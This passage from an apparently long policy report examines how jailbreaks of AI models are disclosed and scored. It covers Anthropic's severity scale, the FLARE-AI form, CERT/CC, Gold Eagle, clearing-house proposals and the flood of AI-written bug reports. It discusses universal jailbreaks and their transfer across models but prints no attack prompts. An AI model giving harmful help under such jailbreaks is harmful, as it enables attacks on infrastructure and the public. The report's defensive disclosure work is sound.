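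The wording is also unclear about a common case, a simple trick that an honest finder reports in private. The trick could get the full score for being "so easy to find that it might as well be public", or zero because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. The higher score is surely right, because the finder's silence doesn't stop other people from finding the same trick. The draft also does not explain who counts as a trusted reporter. Someone unknown to the company may be just as discreet as an established security firm, but the company has no easy way to tell.

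### The channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme at the same time for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Unlike the closed biology bounty, it requires no NDA and lets finders tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that finders may also publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports.

These terms are close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. The main difference from a policy such as Transluce's is that the finder and Anthropic have to agree on a disclosure date, with no standard period to fall back on if they can't. The lack of payment may put off professionals, who can spend weeks on one jailbreak. Because Anthropic isn't paying finders, it also gives up little by letting them talk, whereas a bounty is partly a payment for secrecy.

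Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promised to start preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. It set no response times for less serious jailbreaks. Constant monitoring is an improvement over a mailbox that staff read on weekdays, particularly after a dispute that ran from a Thursday night to a Friday night.

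Anthropic may also share finders' reports outside the company. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, to share the new safeguards it builds in response, and to take part in a federal clearing house for vulnerabilities. After June, it has good reason to want to be the first to tell officials about a jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the company is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about biological ones. The timing supports them, since the open channel appeared when the controls were lifted. But other differences between the two subjects might justify some of the extra secrecy. Security researchers have for decades expected to publish their findings, and defenders can use a report about vulnerable software to repair it, while descriptions of dangerous biology give the public no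 comparable way to protect itself.

The channel probably would not have prevented the events of June. Amazon, which partly owns Anthropic, could already contact the company and reportedly did. The trouble began when people with political access disagreed with Anthropic about severity. The channel will be more useful to finders who can't reach a cabinet secretary or anyone on Anthropic's safeguards team.

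The scale and the channel seem to have changed little since. On 28 November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an "early draft" and still invited reports about Fable 5. By then the company had released newer versions, including Fable 5.1, which came with new security safeguards (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*). It is unclear from the page whether a jailbreak that works only on a newer version belongs in the same channel. The obvious choice is to submit it anyway and name the version.

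### Objections to the scale

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores. The floor offers some protection, because the company can't lower the result after adding up the points. But the company also assigns the points, and if it gives a zero for capability gain, it never considers the other axes. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility. It favors merging the work with a broader effort, such as the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

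The writer is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Moving the scale there would have the same companies work on it with government agencies and outside experts, which is better than leaving it to the companies alone but doesn't make the result independent. It also wouldn't change who scores an individual report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal to allow appeals to an outside expert would help more with that. The two support the CJS scale and want other developers to join it and extend it to other catastrophic risks.

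A harder problem is that Anthropic measures capability gain against whatever attackers can already use, so a jailbreak's score falls as public tools improve. This method is right for deciding what to repair first, because a company gains nothing by rushing to block help that a free scanner provides.

But if two companies' models give the same dangerous help when jailbroken, the comparison could let each company point to the other's model and score its own jailbreak at zero. In its first statement on Amazon's report, Anthropic avoided this by comparing Fable 5 with models that needed no jailbreak to find the vulnerabilities. The scale should require comparison with models that need no jailbreak. It should also require a date on each score and a list of the tools used for comparison, so that an outsider could repeat the test and see whether the result had changed.

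The scale may also underrate vulnerabilities that take many attempts to exploit. Needing many attempts lowers the score for ease of weaponisation, but an attacker can automate them. The lower score is fair where the company's monitoring would catch the repeated attempts, but less fair where an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

Resilient Cyber has a different worry, based on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale that software companies have used for nearly two decades. CVSS scores describe how severe a vulnerability could be in theory, but organisations too often used them alone to decide what to fix. CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair mandates with the decision method that it also recommends for triage. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because none of its four axes covers what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak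 is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Anthropic can't know every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber doubts that most will, since most never did so with CVSS.

None of the axes counts how many companies' models a jailbreak affects, either. 0DIN's scoring system does, according to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It bases 25% of its ten-point score on the share of tested companies whose models fail and 15% on the share of tested models that fail. The rest depends on how many subjects the jailbreak covers and how dangerous the answers are. If a finder thought a jailbreak worked on one of five companies' models and it turned out to work on all five, its 0DIN score would rise by two points for the extra companies alone, but its CJS score might not change, even though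 four more developers would need to hear about it.

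## Getting one report to every affected developer: 2025 to 2026

When a jailbreak works on five companies' models and the finder reports it to one of them, no one is responsible for telling the other four, so the finder has to contact each company separately. Longpre and colleagues, who built the FLARE-AI reporting form, found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

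A flaw can affect many products in two ways. A bank's chatbot and a shopping assistant may both run on the same developer's model. One prompt then works against both, and a repair by that developer may protect both. Alternatively, several developers may have trained separate models that are vulnerable to the same prompt, and each model needs its own repair. The second case is harder to coordinate because the developers are rivals and have no customer relationship that would lead one to warn another.

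### How often jailbreaks transfer

A jailbreak transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. Advocates of shared reporting say this is common but offer few numbers. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is "often present in another", without giving a rate. The FLARE-AI paper supports the point with a 2023 study of universal attacks, which predates the leading models of 2026.

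The more recent figures don't show how often one jailbreak works on several models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, which suggests that weaknesses are common but uneven. The figure doesn't show how many of the prompts worked on both models. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with eight other models tested what the models could do, not whether one jailbreak defeated all their safeguards, and five of the eight were Anthropic's own.

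Even a modest transfer rate would justify warning other developers. If a jailbreak had an independent 20% chance of working on each of ten other developers' models, it would have an 89% chance of working on at least one. But on average it would work on only two, so a finder who sent the prompt to all ten would give about eight unaffected companies a working attack on other companies' products.

### The proposal of March 2025

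The idea of a shared system for AI flaws is slightly older than the bounties for universal jailbreaks. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that AI needed its own version of coordinated disclosure, covering more than security. Organisers tested parts of this at DEF CON, a hacking conference. They gave participants a description of what the model was meant to do, asked for reports with statistical evidence, and had an independent panel settle disputes.

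In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) set out a fuller plan. The paper, written by 34 people from software security, machine learning, law and other fields, called for standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for testers, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and better ways to distribute reports to everyone affected.

The standard report would identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. If the flaw is a bad answer, the report would also state how often the model gives such answers to relevant prompts. A second developer would then know how many attempts to make before concluding that its own model was safe.

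The rules of engagement would set out how testers should work, and a company would promise not to take legal action against a tester unless it had evidence that the tester broke those rules. Longpre and Appel also want finders to be able to report anonymously and still discuss the repair with the company, which an ordinary email address does not allow.

A Disclosure Coordination Center would then route each report. The recipients could include the developer, training data suppliers, sites that host models, app makers, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. For a sensitive flaw, the centre would decide how long the embargo lasts and handle requests to extend it.

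The authors worked for Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, among others, but none worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. Longpre and Appel's summary of the plan does not name anyone to run or fund the centre. Much of the later work has been on the standard report, which researchers could build without waiting for a new institution.

### What the FLARE-AI survey found

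Before designing their form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ways to report AI faults. These included channels at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the CERT/CC and CISA forms, 0DIN's bounty, and several databases of AI incidents. One of the 12, an OECD framework, was a proposed format with no public form.

Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Nine had some route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. That last count includes any company with such a process, however rarely it is used, so it is compatible with the researchers' finding that developers rarely share with competitors. A company could qualify by having a policy for telling governments or affected suppliers.

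The number of fields ranged from seven on OpenAI's security form to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A long form gives triage staff more information, but more people abandon it. The forms also use different categories of harm, so a finder can't simply copy answers between them. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

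The researchers then consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The others came mainly from incident databases, safety groups, coordinators, bounty platforms and policy bodies. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted a detailed one. The group was mostly North American and European, so the consultation provides little evidence of how a Chinese developer, for example, would want to receive a report.

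### How FLARE-AI classifies and routes a report

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions. One diverts reports of illegal sexual images of children to the proper authorities. The others ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. Those two answers sort everything else into four kinds of report:

| | Someone could use it maliciously | No malicious use |
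|---|---|---|
| **Harm has happened** | Security incident, such as a planted instruction that stole a user's email | Real-world incident, such as bad medical advice that injured someone |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability, such as a newly found jailbreak | Hazard, such as a tendency to give bad medical advice |

The finder then sees only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required, and a finder with more to say can fill in up to 30. This is a sensible response to the disagreement between finders and recipients, although some recipients will still have to ask for details.

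The finished report is a file that other organisations' software can read field by field. For example, FLARE-AI can convert it into the format CERT/CC uses. The form suggests recipients based on the models and type of flaw the finder has entered, and the finder chooses among them. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, and the finder can also download the file and send it directly.

FLARE-AI saves a finder from writing a separate report for each developer, but someone still has to work out which developers are affected. It chooses recipients based on the models the finder names, and someone who has tested only one model will name only one. The paper's sample report describes how a researcher extracted part of OpenAI's models by combining ordinary features of the company's programming interface. Any developer that offers the same features might be open to the attack, but the sample lists only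 OpenAI and a general flaw database as recipients.

The researchers have not measured whether the form leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination, and they list all three as future work. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the form's developers fixed both. These sessions tested whether people could fill in the form, but didn't compare it with existing forms or follow a report through to a repair.

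#### Who receives the reports

Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a working demonstration that delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to take them. They did not name those organisations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design but may not have agreed to receive reports.

One confirmed connection is to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* lists VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling system, among the pathways FLARE-AI uses. Until FLARE-AI's developers publish a list of recipients, a finder would be wise to download the report and also send it through each company's own channel.

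### The routes that exist in 2026

CERT/CC comes closest to the centre that the 34 authors wanted. Its staff and an AI security team at the same institute review reports from FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is warranted. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, told Carnegie Mellon University that reporters tend to see a problem in one system and do not check every other supplier for it. CERT/CC can make that check, which fills the gap in FLARE-AI's routing.

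By 2024 CERT/CC had begun handling AI vulnerabilities through its usual procedures, but Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew about coordinators. The university's account describes how a case should be handled but gives no example of a jailbreak that reached several developers this way.

Finders can also write directly to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* accepts a pseudonym and has a box for comments that staff will not pass on. According to the form, CERT/CC shares contact details with the companies concerned unless the finder objects, so anyone who wants to stay anonymous has to change the default.

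This route split in two in the autumn of 2026. On 17 September CISA, which had paid for VINCE, launched a replacement called VINCE-NT, which it hosts itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). People can still reach CERT/CC through the old system, but since 17 November they have had to use the new one if they want CISA to act. Carnegie Mellon's description of FLARE-AI mentions only the old system. FLARE-AI was supposed to save finders from filing the same report more than once, but those who want both CERT/CC and CISA to see a report may still have to file it twice.

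The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks and defences. The members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want them to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. A report that reaches one member could in principle reach the others within hours, through people who know how to handle it. But the finder can't tell whether this has happened, and the agreement doesn't help developers outside the forum.

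**Gold Eagle**, the US government's clearing house, coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, many of which AI models now find, and the distribution of patches. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form this "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its remit is narrower than that name suggests, and the order doesn't mention jailbreaks. If someone used a jailbroken model to find a vulnerability in a hospital's software, Gold Eagle would handle the vulnerability, but it's unclear whether it would also handle the jailbreak.

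The administration announced the Gold Eagle clearinghouse on 14 July, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Participation is voluntary, and the government has not named the companies involved. Anthropic has promised to take part and, separately, to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, so it seems to treat the two kinds of report differently.

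**CVE numbers** serve as shared names for software vulnerabilities, so two companies that discuss the same number know they mean the same fault. OpenAI can issue these numbers for its own products, and it published its rules for doing so on 20 November (OpenAI, 2025). It generally assigns numbers to important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to faults on its own servers. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other faults in a model's behaviour altogether.

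Under those rules, a serious vulnerability in the desktop version of Codex would get a CVE number, because customers have to install the update. A flaw that showed ChatGPT users each other's conversations probably would not, because OpenAI could fix its servers without customers doing anything. This is reasonable if a CVE number is mainly a prompt to install something, but it is less helpful for coordination. Five developers who receive differently worded reports of the same jailbreak have no shared identifier they can use to recognize that they are working on the same problem.

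Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE entries related to machine learning. They must be using a narrow definition that leaves out ordinary bugs in AI software, but the count suggests that the CVE catalogue has hardly begun to cover faults in models. McIlvenny says that CERT/CC can issue CVE numbers for reports that come through FLARE-AI. It is unclear whether CERT/CC would issue one for a jailbreak that the developer's rules exclude.

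These are the options for a finder whose jailbreak may work on several companies' models:

| Route | Does it take jailbreaks? | Who may hear about the report | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Yes | The recipients that the finder selects | At launch, it delivered to only a few organisations |
| CERT/CC | Yes, if staff think coordination is warranted | Affected developers, suppliers and users | Few AI researchers know about it |
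| Frontier Model Forum | Members can share them | Member companies | Outsiders can't see whether members use it |
| Gold Eagle | Its order covers software vulnerabilities | Government, infrastructure companies and open-source developers | Voluntary, with most participants unnamed |
| CVE number from OpenAI | No | The public | Excludes most faults in hosted products |

### Testing the case for an independent clearing house

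Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a new body that would take in jailbreak reports all year from finders whose identities it had checked. It would grade each report on a single scale, with help from outside specialists, and warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Once the embargo ended, it would pay and credit the finder and publish figures on how many jailbreaks it had received, how severe they were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

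The last job may be the most valuable. A developer can now take months to repair a flaw without its customers finding out. A public table of repair times would restore some of the pressure that a publication date puts on software makers. The figures could also show how often jailbreaks transfer, which nobody can judge well while reports are scattered among rival companies.

#### More warnings and more copies

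If a clearing house warned ten companies about a prompt, the prompt could leak from ten more places. If each company had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how many of the ten are vulnerable, because sending the prompt to a company whose model already resists it increases the risk of a leak while protecting almost nobody.

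The clearing house could reduce the number of copies by testing the prompt on each company's model and sending it only to the companies whose models failed. With the 20% transfer rate used above, about two companies would receive the prompt instead of ten, and the chance of a leak would fall to about 2%. Proper testing of a prompt that seldom works takes dozens of attempts on each model. The clearing house would also need a safe place to store any dangerous answers, and permission from the developers, since their terms forbid jailbreaking.

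A company that refused to take part could still get a warning that left out the prompt. But the NDAs some finders signed for a closed bounty may stop them from giving even that warning to anyone except the company that runs the bounty.

#### One store for attackers to rob

Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who defended Anthropic in June, raised this problem about Gold Eagle in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026): "Increased centralization of unpatched vulnerabilities is a juicy target for adversaries." The worry applies even more to jailbreaks. Fixes for them are usually partial, so they can stay useful to attackers longer than software vulnerabilities.

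FLARE-AI avoids the problem by storing nothing, but a body that keeps no records can't enforce an embargo or notice that a company has missed its deadline. It would be better for the clearing house to keep the date, the grade, the models affected and each company's progress, while the finder or the first developer keeps the prompt. The clearing house would have to hold the prompt briefly for testing and grading, but could then delete it. An intruder who stole the remaining records would still learn which models were weak, which is bad, but that would be much less useful to them than a collection of working attacks.

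In August, Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC did not have enough analysts for a programme of Gold Eagle's size, and the publication warned that reports might wait weeks or months unless funding increased. A jailbreak report delayed that long would reach other developers later than if the finder had emailed them.

#### Competition law and liability

Developers have two legal reasons to hesitate. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and a company's records of what it knew and when might help someone sue it.

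In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits liability for companies that share information about cybersecurity threats and exempts the sharing from antitrust law. Gold Eagle relies on the Act, but Congress has kept it in force through short extensions, and the latest runs only until 11 December 2026, according to Security Magazine. Industry groups have warned that companies would disclose fewer threats if the Act lapsed, Defense One (2026) reported.

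The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the antitrust fears "largely hollow". It cites a joint statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that distinguishes technical information about threats from sensitive business information such as prices. It argues that companies hold back because government clearing houses are too slow to be useful.

That argument is persuasive when developers share a prompt and its success rate, which have nothing to do with prices. It would be weaker if they used the same meetings to agree on when to release models or how strict their safeguards should be. A clearing house should therefore handle only flaws, their severity and repairs. Even if Congress renews the Act, it may not cover every jailbreak. Lawmakers wrote it for cybersecurity, so a prompt that draws out information about a pathogen might not count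 as a cyber threat.

Concern about liability is harder to dismiss, because a clearing house would create a dated record of every warning, and a developer that ignored one would find it difficult to claim ignorance. That might discourage companies from joining. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it after public criticism. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite this as evidence that developers worry about such lawsuits. The record is also a good reason for the public to want a clearing house, and it would help a company that could show it had made a prompt repair.

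#### Who pays

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating developers pay for the bounties. The developers can afford it, but they would be funding the body that grades them. Paying per report would worsen this conflict of interest, because every severe grade would require a developer to pay and also harm its reputation. A fixed annual fee, based on company size and committed for several years, would give developers less influence over individual decisions.

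If the clearing house warned a developer that refused to pay, the others would have less reason to keep paying. But withholding the warning could harm people who had no part in the decision not to pay. The clearing house should warn every affected developer and keep the other benefits, such as shared defences and a say in the grading scale, for members.

Government money would avoid dependence on the developers, but CERT/CC's situation shows that it can fall short too. In Luta Security's article *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris advises anyone starting such a programme to measure repair rates and times before it begins. Otherwise nobody could show the funders that the programme had helped.

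#### Whether finders must identify themselves

The proposals differ on anonymity. The 34 authors wanted companies to accept anonymous reports, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the clearing house check every submitter's identity and bind them to a narrower form of NDA. Identity checks make sense before the clearing house pays someone or shows them other people's findings, but less sense as a condition for reporting a danger. Someone who has broken a company's terms to find a jailbreak may prefer not to give a name, and the prompt can be tested no matter who sent it. The clearing house could accept anonymous reports and require identification only from finders who want a reward.

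### What to send instead of the full prompt

In the first message, most developers need to know which model the finder tested, what kind of harmful help it gave, how often the attack worked, and whether the finder plans to publish, but they don't need the prompt itself. They can then assign staff, watch for unusual activity and ask for more through a secure channel. Leaving out the prompt also lets a finder warn ten companies without sending each of them a copy of the attack.

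A developer learns more from a test result. If the clearing house reports that a prompt succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts on the company's latest model, the company knows it has a problem and roughly how large it is. It can then request the prompt, or let the clearing house repeat the test after each attempted repair. The second option keeps the prompt at the clearing house, but engineers may find it hard to fix the problem without seeing the prompt.

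Developers can also share defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearing house host data for training safety classifiers, as carmakers share crash data from self-driving vehicles. The data would need almost as much protection as the original prompt, because examples that teach a classifier to recognise an attack may be working attacks. The clearing house could let developers train their classifiers on its computers and take away only the finished classifier. Sharing data would work best for companies whose classifiers are similar enough to train on the same examples.

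When a severe jailbreak works on several models, some engineers at each affected company will probably need the exact prompt. The clearing house could send the warning to everyone, test the models, and then release the prompt to a named person at each company whose model failed.

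## Response times, legal deadlines and the flood of AI-written reports: to December 2026

Once a report reaches the right developer, the finder has to wait for the company to acknowledge it, decide whether the fault is real and how serious it is, repair the fault, and agree to a publication date. Each stage has its own timescale, and a company that answers within a day may still take a year to make the repair. During 2026, a flood of reports written by AI tools slowed the first two stages at many companies. The same tools also made it more likely that an attacker would find a vulnerability before the developer had repaired it.

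### What the companies promise

Companies make their firmest promises about acknowledging reports. Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions to its public bounty within three business days, and OpenAI aims to do the same. In the standard security file for its open-source projects, Microsoft has long told people who report vulnerabilities to expect a response within 24 hours.

The later promises are looser. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 commits the company to evaluate findings "promptly", to make its best efforts to keep the finder informed, and to repair a confirmed vulnerability "to the extent feasible". Its February 2025 policy also offered, where applicable, to confirm its repair strategy "within an established timeline", a phrase that is absent from the 2026 text. The promise was weak because Anthropic never said what the timeline was, but it gave a finder grounds to ask for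 one.

In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI promised a prompt first response and timely repair of confirmed vulnerabilities, again without giving a number of days. It also promised a detailed explanation to anyone whose finding it downgraded, which is useful because the finder can then send the missing evidence.

People who report jailbreaks have even less assurance of a timely reply. OpenAI's three-day target and Anthropic's three-day promise don't cover jailbreak reports, which are excluded from the OpenAI policy and the Anthropic bounty that contain them. Anthropic gives no response time for the separate address where it wants jailbreaks sent, and the terms of its closed biology bounty don't specify how long grading takes. The channel for cyber jailbreaks has round-the-clock monitoring, but that doesn't guarantee a reply by a set time.

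A company can reasonably promise a date for acknowledging a report but not for repairing the fault. Staff can always send a reply, but some faults take an afternoon to repair and others require a redesign. The company could still promise, for example, a severity rating within ten business days and a progress report every two weeks after that, since neither commits engineers to a repair they might not manage.

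### Reports that got no real answer

The best-known failure is xAI's handling of a report from Rich Barton-Cooper in October 2025. He sent his universal jailbreak to the safety mailbox, following the instructions on xAI's bounty page, and got an automated response. He had received nothing else when he and Gleave published their account ten months later, in August 2026.

xAI's automated reply technically acknowledged the report within moments. But an acknowledgement is useful because the finder learns that a person has the message, and an automated reply shows only that the mail server works. Companies should therefore exclude automated replies when they measure acknowledgement times. Barton-Cooper could not tell whether staff had blocked the prompt, judged it trivial or never opened the email, and he would have needed to respond differently in each case.

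Another complaint, about Anthropic, is much harder to assess because it is one person's claim on an obscure site. According to clawdbytes (2026), a researcher wrote to the company's jailbreak address and received no reply from it, human or automated, in 94 days, and got only two template responses in all. This is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats reports in general. Anyone could easily test it by sending a few genuine reports and recording the replies.

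Established organisations do better, but not reliably. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get a finding noticed, which most finders can't do. They also cite the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 safety index, which gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Those grades cover the quality of a company's testing and its use of outside input, but not its response times.

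Repair times are just as poorly documented. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, November 2026) described dozens of vulnerabilities that the firm Alt Security had found in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let AI assistants work with other computer systems. The affected software included a product from Amazon's cloud business, and the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Makers had released fixes for the five vulnerabilities that Alt Security had identified publicly, but not for many of those it had disclosed privately.

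That contrast could mean that publicity leads to fixes, but it may also arise partly because finders who follow coordinated disclosure usually wait for the fix before they publish. Separating the two explanations would require the dates of each report, fix and publication, which the article doesn't give.

### Whether fear of lawsuits keeps companies silent

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability, and not just a badly staffed mailbox, may explain xAI's silence. A person suing for negligence has a stronger case with evidence that the company could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. If an employee answers a jailbreak report with "we have confirmed this and rate it as critical", and a criminal uses the same jailbreak six months later, the email shows that the company knew of the danger, had judged it serious and left it open. Without the email, the company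 could argue that it had received thousands of messages and had no reason to single out this one.

The argument explains some kinds of silence better than others. A company has reason to be careful about putting a severity rating in writing, but it concedes nothing by confirming that a person has read the report and passed it to a team. Withholding that confirmation gives little protection, because the finder keeps a copy of the report and an automated reply helps show when it arrived. A jury might then see that the company received a warning but has no evidence that it acted on it.

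The fight over the liability bill SB 3444 showed that companies worry about lawsuits. But Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start, so this worry does not lead every developer to the same position. There is no direct evidence of xAI's motive, and understaffing explains the facts equally well without assuming a legal strategy.

Either way, a company can keep its confirmation of receipt separate from its internal assessment, and have lawyers approve the confirmation's wording in advance. Legislators could go further and provide that a prompt, honest reply to a finder does not count as an admission of fault.

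### How AI-written reports strain intake

A language model can write a fluent vulnerability report in seconds, with a severity rating and plausible code, whether or not the vulnerability exists. Staff may need an hour to establish that a reported vulnerability isn't real. In May 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects, said that submissions had grown significantly across the industry over the previous year. It welcomed the new tools in many ways because they let more people look for faults, but its own queue kept growing.

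AI-written reports cause trouble because they take far less work to send than to check. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to send 1,000 reports a month, of which 1% are valid and earn $250 each. The sender makes $2,500 for very little work. If staff spend 20 minutes on each report, the company spends 333 hours, about a month's work for two employees, to find ten small bugs. Meanwhile, a report of a serious data leak may be waiting behind 600 reports of bugs that don't exist.

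#### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub's answer was to pay strangers less and proven finders more. From 27 July 2026, its public bounty paid fixed sums, and a permanent invitation-only programme paid higher ones, as GitHub (2026) announced:

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

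GitHub cut payouts in its public bug bounty programme by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical finding had previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. Finders qualify for the better-paid VIP tier with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Members also get faster responses.

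GitHub added a limit based on a finder's track record on HackerOne. People below the threshold can submit up to four initial reports. In the example above, that would cut the sender's expected income from $2,500 to $10. It would hardly affect a customer who comes across a stranger's data and needs to report it once. The people most likely to lose out are honest beginners whose first four reports are mistaken, and anyone who finds something critical and gets a third to a half of what GitHub would have paid a month earlier.

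#### Google's freeze

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the Go programming language and the web framework Angular. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google had complained as early as March of a surge in AI-generated reports, including reports of hallucinated bugs, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

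The freeze is partial. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) notes that Google still accepts reports about the supply chain of these projects, meaning the systems that build and distribute the code, and will process everything it received before October. Vulnerabilities closely tied to its AI products go to the separate AI bounty, which the freeze does not affect. Google also invited finders to try its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to the code. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

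Still, anyone who found a real vulnerability in one of the affected projects lost the obvious way to be paid for reporting it because of other people's invalid reports. Google's choice is understandable as an emergency measure, since volunteer maintainers outside the company were also checking the submissions. But it would be a bad lasting policy, because attackers can keep using the same AI tools to search the same code.

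#### Asking for a working proof

Anthropic asks every finder to validate the vulnerability and provide a working proof of concept. It may close a false or theoretical report as "Not Applicable" if a scanner or an AI wrote it. The rule does not forbid AI help. This is sensible because staff can't reliably tell who wrote a report, and an AI-written report of a real vulnerability is as useful as any other. The rule also moves the work of checking to the sender, who profits from the report.

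The rule needs some adjustment for faults in AI products, because a working jailbreak may fail on the first few tries, and a finder who saw a stranger's conversation may have rightly kept no copy. A screenshot of a jailbroken model is also poor evidence, and a conversation ID is better, because any chatbot can now write a convincing fake transcript.

Companies can automate much of the checking of jailbreak reports, which is an advantage over reports about ordinary software. A company can send the reported prompt to its own model 59 times, use a classifier to judge the answers, and have a person review only the reports whose prompts succeeded at least once. This takes some computing time, but a false report about a complicated program can take an engineer much longer to rule out, because they first have to build the conditions in which the vulnerability would appear.

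Filtering can also happen before anyone sends a report. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, that is about one report for every 20 findings. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have founded Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects.

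#### OpenAI's higher rewards

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards while others were cutting theirs. Pogorelec reported that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, before bonuses. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days.

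OpenAI's policy has much in common with GitHub's, although the two look like opposites. OpenAI multiplies the reward for a high-quality report, and explains that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the bug and develop the fix. Its five-tier loyalty programme pays larger bonuses to people in the higher tiers. Both companies are trying to pay more per useful report to people who have sent useful reports before.

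They differ in what they offer a stranger. Higher public rewards attract good researchers, but they also attract more invented bugs, since even a tiny chance of $30,000 may justify a submission that takes almost no effort. OpenAI may be able to handle this because its engineers use the company's own models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. If those models can dismiss an invented bug in a minute, the number of reports matters much less. A small company without such tools would do better to start with GitHub's limit on submissions.

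### Why publication deadlines are getting shorter

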